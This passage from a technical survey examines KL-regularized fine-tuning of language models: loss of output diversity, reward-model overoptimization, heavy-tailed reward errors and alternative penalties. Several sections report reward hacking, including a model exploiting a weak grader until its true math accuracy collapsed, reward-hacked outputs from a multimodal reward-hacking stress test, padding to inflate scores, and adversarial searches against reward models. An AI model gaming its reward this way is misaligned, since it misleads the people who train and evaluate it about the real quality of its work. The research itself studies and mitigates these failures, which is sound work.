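The rare answer becomes about three times as probable, but all of its added probability comes from the wrong answers. The common answer remains 15 times as likely as the rare one for any choice of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution varied only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By a less demanding standard, no valuable variety has been lost, since the target keeps all the variety the reference model had among its right answers.

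The target also cannot reduce the chance of finding a right answer in many attempts. With right-or-wrong rewards, its success rate on each prompt is at least as high as the reference model's, so its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is at least as high too. If a trained model does worse than its reference model on this measure, the cause must be incomplete optimization, poor generalization to new problems or a different objective.

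### Forward and reverse KL

Fine-tuning can reduce the variety of a model's output because the target is narrow or because the model fails to cover a broad target. The second explanation usually involves the direction of the KL divergence. The reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over responses from the model π, and the forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over responses from the target p. KL-regularized fine-tuning minimizes the reverse KL to the target π*.

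Textbooks call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering. For example, suppose the target gives three responses probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%, and a very limited model can either concentrate on the first response, with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, or spread its probability evenly over all three. The reverse KL is 0.63 for the concentrated option and 0.68 for the even one, so minimizing it selects the concentrated option, which nearly ignores the third response. The forward KL is 1.58 for the concentrated option and 0.32 for the even one, so minimizing it selects the even option, which puts a third of the probability on a response the target rarely gives.

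This trade-off disappears when a model can represent the target exactly, because matching the target makes both divergences zero. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-peaked target. A single bell curve fitted to it covers one peak under the reverse KL and spreads over both under the forward KL, but a flexible distribution with a separate probability for each outcome matches both peaks under either divergence. Language models are much closer to the flexible case, so the textbook contrast is little help in predicting where perfect training would end.

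The reverse KL may still explain a loss of variety when training stops before reaching its target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) blames it for the loss of variety in reasoning models. As β approaches zero with right-or-wrong rewards, the target becomes the reference model restricted to its right answers, which may be varied. But the reward term in the gradient grows in proportion to 1/β, so training increasingly resembles plain reward maximization and no longer preserves the variety in its target.

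Changing the direction of the penalty is not the same as minimizing a forward KL to a target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the penalty is KL(π₀‖π), the solution is

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so they again keep their reference odds. In the example above, at β = 0.1, this penalty would leave wrong answers with a probability of 6.6%, compared with 0.01% under the usual penalty, and the common right answer would still be 15 times as likely as the rare one. The mass it "covers" here is mostly wrong answers. That may be why *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual direction worked better for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

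### Measured losses

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that training on human feedback made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across prompts. To find where in training this happens, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety after each training stage in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

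The Think models learned to reason from examples written by two other models. The Instruct models started from the first Think model and learned from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Models | Imitating examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
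|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Imitating examples, which involves neither a reward nor a KL penalty, reduced variety the most. Reinforcement learning, run without a KL penalty, had little effect on average. This counts against the claim that maximizing reward without a KL penalty must produce degenerate text. But the RL-Zero models also improved little. They solved 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

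Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 57–64% of the decline in variety remained on mathematics, so more than half of it was real narrowing. Less than 10% remained on one set of programming tasks. In creative writing, the final models used more varied vocabulary than the base model, but their stories were much more alike in meaning. Judges still preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

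Reasoning researchers often measure variety indirectly with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with no KL penalty. On the benchmark MATH-500, plain policy-gradient training raised Pass@1 from 64.5% to 75.5%. Pass@256 fell on all four benchmarks:

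| Benchmark | Base model | Policy gradient | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

(AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the fall from 53.3% to 50.0% is a single problem.)

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overtraining. The model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise Pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. On OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised average Pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered Pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

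Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem could still contribute to Pass@k and skips those that could contribute almost nothing. It gives most of the remaining weight to problems with no successes in eight attempts, where training can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. The method restored Pass@256, as the last column shows, but its Pass@1 was lower than GRPO's on every benchmark where both figures are available. Stopping after five passes also recovered part of the loss. These experiments used one training set and models of one size.

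The loss of variety can begin very early in training. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that the reasoning of two vision-language models became much less varied in the first 20 steps of GRPO.

### Expected return

In January 2026, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a cause that does not depend on the target at all. They consider a model with a separate adjustable score for each outcome, trained by following the exact gradient of the average reward. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and advantage aᵢ, meaning its reward minus the current average, then

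rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, so the more common of two equally good outcomes is reinforced more, which widens the gap between them.

In the earlier example, the average reward at the start is 0.32, so both right answers have an advantage of 0.68. The common answer's push is 0.3 · 0.68 = 0.204, and the rare one's is 0.02 · 0.68 = 0.0136. If we treat the wrong answers as a single outcome and follow the equation until their probability falls to 1%, the odds of the common right answer against the rare one rise from 15 to 1 to about 200 to 1. Both answers earn the same reward throughout, so the change must come from the path that training takes.

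Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that KL regularization only opposes it, but their theorem covers average reward without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the equal-reward result applies, and complete optimization would return the odds to 15 to 1. The force restoring those odds is proportional to β, so when β is small, a training run can end long before the penalty has had much effect.

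An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With the usual KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one answer. Most of these gave 1, which the base model already favored. The target keeps the base model's odds, so any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction.

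### Matching a target distribution

GDC and its successors start by specifying a target distribution. For right-or-wrong rewards, Kruszewski and colleagues use the reference model with its wrong answers removed, p(y) ∝ π₀(y) · v(y), where v is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The normalizing constant is the reference model's success rate, which they can estimate by sampling.

Their method, α-DPG, trains on the model's own samples and gives each right answer a signal that depends on

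(p(y) / π(y))^(1 − α)

If the model produces an answer a quarter as often as the target does, this factor is 4 at α = 0, 2 at α = 0.5 and close to 1 as α approaches 1. A low α therefore favors right answers that the model produces too rarely, and α = 0 gives the forward KL that GDC minimizes. When α is near 1, all right answers are treated nearly the same, as in ordinary reward maximization. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the factor because it can become very large for answers the model rarely gives.

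On theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof, α-DPG achieved the highest Pass@256 of any method compared when α was low, and a better Pass@1 when α was high. The target keeps the reference model's relative odds among correct proofs, so the method can prevent the drift towards common proofs, but it isn't designed to make rare proofs relatively more common than they were at the start.

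FlowRL, from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, is meant to produce responses in proportion to the exponential of their reward instead of maximizing reward. It adapts a method from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. A small extra network estimates the normalizing constant Z, and training minimizes the square of

log Z + log π(y) − r(y)/β − log π₀(y)

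This is zero for every response when π is the target of KL-regularized fine-tuning. So the basic form of FlowRL has the same target as reward maximization with a KL penalty, and any benefit must come from how it optimizes toward that target.

The final version changes the target because it divides both log probabilities by the number of tokens, but not the reward. Zhu and colleagues divide by length to keep long responses from destabilizing training. They use an inverse temperature of 15, so for two responses of 1,000 tokens, a perfect solution would behave as if β were 1/15,000, which is a very weak penalty for a method meant to preserve variety.

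Zhu and colleagues report that FlowRL beat GRPO by 10.0% and PPO by 5.1% on average across mathematics benchmarks and produced more varied solutions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that FlowRL remains prone to mode-seeking because it still minimizes a reverse KL. *GFlowRL* (2026) keeps the approach but estimates Z from each group of sampled responses instead of learning it with an extra network, which was unstable when trained alongside a very large model.

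### Changing the reward

The equal-reward result also points to a remedy: give rare correct answers a higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). From the responses whose reward reaches a threshold, it picks as an anchor the one that the reference model finds most likely, z. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β · log[π₀(z) / π₀(y)]

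The bonus exactly cancels the differences in probability between good responses under the reference model, so they are all equally likely under the new target. In the example, at β = 0.1, the rare answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.27, and each right answer has a probability of about 50%.

When the task was to give 1 or 2, many runs with MARA gave both numbers almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to answer creative requests. A reward model not used in training scored GRPO's answers at 1.32, MARA's at 1.45, and those from MARA combined with the forward KL penalty at 1.60. The combination also gave more distinct answers per prompt, 4.62 compared with 3.96. Variety in meaning, by one measure, did not improve and stayed below the base model's.

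Giving every good response the same probability is risky for long texts. A correct solution can have very many clumsy variants. The reference model gives these variants low probability, which is useful information, but MARA's target discards it. In practice, the method compares only responses that the model has sampled, which limits the problem.

Sinha and colleagues instead use inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the probability of its outcome. This cancels the multiplication by probability in their equation, and the model settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They estimate the probabilities from each group of samples. If 12 of 16 attempts reach one right answer and one attempt reaches another, the rewards for those answers become 1/0.75 = 1.33 and 1/0.0625 = 16. A minimum probability limits the largest rewards. With a minimum of 0.2,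 the rare answer would get 5.

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a gentler version from an objective that includes the entropy of the final answers. Its bonus is proportional to −log p, which is 0.29 for the common answer here and 2.77 for the rare one. This is close to what the critics of the KL penalty recommended, since the objective rewards variety directly.

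Sinha and colleagues tested their method on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems that each have a known list of valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model found:

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

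All three methods used a KL penalty, but this penalty evidently did not keep GRPO's answers varied. FlowRL did no better than GRPO on two of the three tasks. But the gains from inverse probability scaling depended on its settings. On causal graphs, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% as the group size and the minimum probability changed, with no steady trend.

The method preserves variety only among outcomes, and someone has to define which outcomes count as different. In a grid experiment with two equally good destinations, it kept visits to both about equally frequent but still converged on a few routes to each. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, all correct solutions have the same outcome, so scaling by the frequency of that answer would not preserve different ways of reaching it.

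Both MARA and inverse probability scaling also improved on REINVENT, a standard method for training models to propose drug molecules, but the gains are hard to compare. On the SYNTH task, with a reward threshold of 0.85, GX-Chen and colleagues report an increase from 1,614 good molecules to 1,796, while Sinha and colleagues report an increase from 418 to 1,580. Sinha and colleagues' gain looks far larger mainly because their baseline is about a quarter of GX-Chen and colleagues'.

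## Errors in the reward model

The methods for restoring variety still favor responses that the reward model scores highly, so if the scores are wrong, these methods produce a varied set of bad answers. Control as inference helps only a little here because it mostly takes the reward as given. In a control problem, the designer usually writes down the reward, and it defines the task. Control as inference therefore predicts how a wrong reward changes the target distribution, but not how often rewards are wrong or by how much.

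Korbak and colleagues also take the reward model as given, which they list as a limitation of their paper. They note that reward models are easy to fool and that the people who label the data often disagree. In the studies they cite, annotators agreed with each other on 68–72% of comparisons and with the researchers on 63–77%.

Errors in the reward model can make the target policy confidently wrong, because the target is a posterior that treats the reward as evidence. Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and 60% of people prefer the first, but the reward model predicts that 60% prefer the second. At β = 0.1, the target gives the second response a probability of 98.3%, whereas a correct reward would give it 1.7%. A β of 0.1 has the same effect as counting the mistaken prediction ten times. The target would be just as sharp with a correct reward, so its sharpness doesn't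 indicate whether the reward is right.

### Reward overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as optimization continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

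The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score fitted these curves:

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing.

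In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a large enough penalty prevented overoptimization.

Independent Gaussian errors in the scores can't explain the fall in true reward, because they shrink the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

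Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not eliminate overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

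### Why reward grows with the square root of KL

Korbak and colleagues left open why reward rises roughly in proportion to √KL during training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which reported this pattern, offers a possible explanation. If training moves a model a small distance in some direction, the reward changes in proportion to the distance and the KL divergence in proportion to its square, so the change in reward is proportional to √KL. The paper also includes a guess that this linear relationship between reward and √KL might be an upper bound.

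Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves such a bound for rewards whose tails under the reference model are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The Bayesian derivation in fact contains what the proof needs. The objective J(π) can never exceed β · log Z, so for any policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference model,

average reward ≤ β · K + β · log Z

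This holds at every positive β, whatever value the developers used in training. Shift the rewards so that their average under the reference model is zero. If they are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then log Z = σ²/(2β²), and the right-hand side becomes β · K + σ²/(2β). It is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives

gain in average reward ≤ σ · √(2K)

The target distributions for Gaussian rewards reach this limit exactly, and no policy, including a half-trained one, exceeds it. Best-of-n comes close. With n = 1,000 and σ = 1, its KL divergence is at most 5.9, so the limit is 3.4, and the highest of 1,000 Gaussian rewards averages 3.2. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed the limit, although rewards with heavier tails would raise it.

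The bound applies to the score that training optimizes. To bound the true reward, Mroueh subtracts a term for the reward model's overestimation. If that term grows with the KL divergence, the true reward can fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the proof assumes this growth, so the size of the error is again an input to the mathematics.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the error to the amount of preference data. In their model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward, and a fraction p of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons can gain at most

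σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contains no information about other responses, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those 2M. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons would justify increasing the KL divergence by about 2.3 nats (its unit when the logarithms are natural).

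Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the highest gold score that optimization reached before the score stalled or declined. With noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well, while √M and M fitted much worse. The results were similar for best-of-n and for the target distribution itself, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. They did not train any language models against the proxies. The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic, because a reward model is useful only if it generalizes from some responses to others.

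### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that if the reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, whether a KL penalty can protect the true reward depends on how common extreme errors are, specifically on whether the error distribution is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. Gaussian distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

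With light-tailed errors, a weaker penalty can still bring true gains. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true reward under the target grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that

- the error and the true reward are both light-tailed
- the true reward has no upper limit
- the error is independent of the true reward.

Independence means that knowing how good a response is tells you nothing about its error. It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose the true reward is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks mediocre responses with large errors, because an error of 6 is far more common than a true reward of 6. The average true reward of the selected responses approaches 1 and never grows beyond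 that. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0, but within the mediocre group the selection favors the better responses.)

Heavy tails cause a worse failure. Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, so that its average is 2. It exceeds 100,000 with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Now raise the total probability of those responses to 0.001 and scale down all the others to make room. The KL divergence is

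0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹⁰) + 0.999 · log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)) ≈ 0.0161 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.015

Even if all those responses scored only just above 100,000, the change would add 100 to the average reward. With Gaussian rewards and σ = 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.17. Further into the tail, an even smaller divergence of 0.0003 nats is enough to give rewards above a billion a probability of 0.00001, which adds at least 10,000 to the average.

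If those huge scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because 99.9% of the responses come from the same distribution as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target on average and stays within the limit. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

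In this example, the target distribution does not exist. Its normalizing constant would be

Z = ∫ (2/t³) · exp(t/β) dt, for t from 1 to infinity

The exponential outgrows t³ at every β, however large, so Z is infinite and no probability distribution is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). The KL-regularized objective also has no maximum, since a policy that goes further into the tail always scores higher. Control as inference avoided this case by requiring rewards with an upper bound, but a learned reward model may have no useful bound.

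The proof shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Ten million responses sampled from the reference model would have only a 0.1% chance of including one with a reward above 100,000. Training could still find extremely overrated responses gradually if moderately overrated ones resemble them. Kwa and colleagues think that a fixed KL target is also risky because, once the average score is high, a model can gain more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

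Under slightly stronger assumptions about the tails, Kwa and colleagues found the same split when keeping only responses that score above a threshold t, so the problem is not specific to the KL divergence. As t rises, average true quality grows without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent, but returns to its original value if they are heavy-tailed.

### The tails of real reward models

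A language model with a limited response length has a finite number of possible responses, so its rewards always have a maximum. The practical issue is whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model.

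The scores were approximately Gaussian for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent the output of a real reference model. Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed to attack language models. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 above the average of the Llama text, and its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Using it for 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

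This suggests that the errors of these two models are light-tailed. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error.

If errors in the reward model were both light-tailed and independent of quality, overoptimization should not occur, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, and that optimizing for them also activates features people dislike. Padding fits this explanation, because it can raise an answer's score while lowering its quality. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. In either case, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why fine-tuning works as well as it does with imperfect rewards.

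### Bounded rewards

An upper bound on the reward makes Z finite, so the target exists, but it may still be a bad target. Clipping the power-law reward at 100 gives every response in the tail a reward of exactly 100. These responses have a total probability of 10⁻⁴ under the reference, but 98% under the target at β = 1, 53% at β = 10 and 1.3% at β = 20. The bound protects the model only if it is low enough relative to β, and a bound that low also limits how much the model can learn from correct rewards.

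Clipping can introduce errors of its own. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its rewards, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward, so the agent isn't trained to distinguish between them. Clipping is safer where the exact size of the reward matters less, as in Atari games, where researchers commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

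In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned a reward of +5 and every other response earned −1. A much larger model judged between 45% and 68% of the trained models' outputs to be reward hacking, depending on the algorithm and the trained model's size. The researchers designed this reward to be exploited, so the test shows only that bounding the reward does not prevent reward hacking when the wrong response earns the highest reward.

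Their more realistic comparison varied what the reward measured. A reward that checked only the form of the output, and tended to favor refusals, led to hacking in 42.6% of outputs from a 2-billion-parameter model and 18.3% from a 32-billion-parameter one. Also checking the answer against a reference reduced these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the smaller model's rate to 27.7%, because keywords are easy to insert without using the image.

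### χ² penalties

The power-law example defeats the KL penalty because KL charges so little for making a very rare response somewhat less rare. The χ² divergence, which also appears in Russo's analysis of success conditioning, charges far more. For the policy that gives a probability of 0.001 to rewards above 100,000, it is about

0.001² / 10⁻¹⁰ = 10,000

compared with a KL divergence of 0.015. If the rewards have a finite variance σ² under the reference model, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a bound for every policy:

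gain in average reward ≤ σ · √χ²

This bound covers many heavy-tailed rewards, but not all. A reward that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the bound applies, even though the KL target still does not exist. The 1/t² reward has infinite variance, so its average is unbounded even under a χ² limit, although it grows extremely slowly as the policy moves further into the tail.

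Maximizing the average reward minus c · χ² also leads to a different solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/(2c))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response's weight now grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially, so a single enormous error has much less influence. The result no longer has the form of a posterior with an exponential likelihood.

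However, a χ² penalty also discourages rare responses that are good. Raising the success rate on a problem from 50% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 and a χ² divergence of at least 0.64. If the rate starts at 1% instead, the minimum KL divergence is about 10 times as high and the minimum χ² divergence is about 125 times as high. The two divergences also differ widely for best-of-n sampling. With n = 1,000, Mroueh's bounds are 5.9 for KL and 499 for χ².

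The closest experiments use the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 equals log(1 + χ²). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed limit on this kind of divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In tests with artificially heavy tails and with token sequences chosen to attack the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced the inflation of extreme scores. They also brought the proxy and gold rewards into closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

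These results support penalizing rare responses more strongly, but they do not test a χ² penalty directly. Order-2 Rényi divergence is the logarithm of one plus the χ² divergence, so a hard limit on one is equivalent to a hard limit on the other. The two differ when used as penalties subtracted from the reward. In the power-law example, the Rényi penalty is only 9.2, against a gain of at least 100, and it grows so slowly that the objective still has no maximum.

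### Gradient regularization and reference resets

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to steer training towards responses that the reward model scores accurately, without tying the language model to its starting point. They reason that responses with similar meanings should have similar true rewards, so if a trivial change, such as extra brackets, raises the score sharply, the score is probably wrong. Training should therefore avoid sharp peaks in the reward.

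Gradient regularization does this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared length of the objective's gradient, because the gradient tends to be large near sharp peaks. The method computes the gradient, moves the model's parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to estimate the gradient of the penalty. In one set of experiments, the method raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

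Reference resets work less directly. Developers keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current model. This affects the target distribution only by weakening the penalty, since i rounds at temperature β have the same target as one round at β/i. But resets did better than any fixed β that Ackermann and colleagues tried with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, so the benefit must come from the path that training takes. Within each round, the gradient first grew and then shrank, and as it shrank the reward model became more accurate on the current model's responses.

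On a summarization task with a gold reward model as judge, resets raised the Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the other three models, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly lower with resets (82.0%) than without them (82.5%).

Ackermann and colleagues then compared all the methods on general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. The table gives win rates against reference answers for Qwen models of three sizes:

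| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All of these runs used early stopping, so the KL penalty evidently had an effect beyond that of early stopping, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

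The differences were larger when a small language model graded answers to school mathematics problems. Without regularization, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the grader's errors, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. When a program checked the answers instead, the same model scored 72.9% without regularization and 75.7% with gradient regularization, so most of the benefit of gradient regularization depended on the grader being exploitable.

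*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) combines reference updates with a selective KL penalty for image generators. It applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples that the main reward model rates much higher than two other reward models do. The paper reports less reward hacking without slower learning, but image rewards may fail differently from text rewards.

Repeated resets gradually remove the protection that the original reference model provides, and after enough rounds the target maximizes the reward model's score. Gradient regularization has no such target distribution, and the theory behind it assumes continuous actions and a smoothly varying true reward, neither of which describes text well. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favor errors that are broad and flat, although they saw no case of this. A steady preference for longer answers might be such an error,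 because no single word changes the score much, so the error would barely show in the gradient.

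## The reference model as a prior

The target distribution is a posterior whose prior is the reference model, so it can be bad even when the reward model is perfect. The reference model can make the target worse by giving almost no probability to good responses or too much to bad ones.

### Overconfident reference policies

Robotics researchers often build a reference policy by training a neural network on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action in each state. They then improve on that policy with reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty for deviating from it. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) shows that this method can fail badly in states the expert never visited.

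The network outputs a Gaussian distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Near the demonstrations, the variance reflects how much the expert's actions vary. Far from them, the data doesn't determine the variance, and in practice it collapsed to nearly zero, which made the reference policy most certain in the states with the least data.

If the new policy is also Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ², its divergence from the reference policy is

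KL = log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

If the two means differ by 0.5, the squared gap adds 12.5 to the penalty when σ₀² is 0.01 and 125 when it is 0.001. The penalty's gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀², so it can outweigh the reward and pull the policy back to μ₀ even where μ₀ is a poor action.

To isolate this effect, Rudner and colleagues gave the reference policy a fixed mean that achieves 60% of the best performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. On simulated walking and running robots, smaller variances made the KL penalty and the gradients explode, and returns collapsed or improved more slowly. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

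A minimum variance keeps the penalty finite, but it still pulls the policy towards bad actions in unfamiliar states, where the penalty should weaken. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a non-parametric method that predicts by comparing a new state with the recorded ones. Its variance grows as the new state becomes less like them.

They tested the remedy on a simulated hand that has to open a door. Every reference policy had the same mean, which succeeds about 80% of the time without any reinforcement learning, and only the variance differed. With the Gaussian process's variance, the trained policy succeeded almost every time. With variances from ensembles or Bayesian neural networks, it never succeeded more than about 20% of the time.

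The Gaussian process was practical because the datasets were small. With 15,000 recorded steps, it raised the time for each round of training from 12 to 47 seconds, and the computation for each evaluation grows with the square of the amount of data. The same method therefore can't be applied directly to language models, which learn from trillions of tokens.

### Tokens with near-zero probability

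The nearest equivalent in a language model is a good token to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. Here the penalty grows much more slowly, because there is no squared distance to divide by a tiny variance. Always writing a token with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ gives a penalty of 13.8 nats. Making that token a million times rarer, at 10⁻¹², only doubles the penalty to 27.6 nats. The gradient of the exact penalty with respect to the network's token scores also grows only logarithmically as the reference probability falls.

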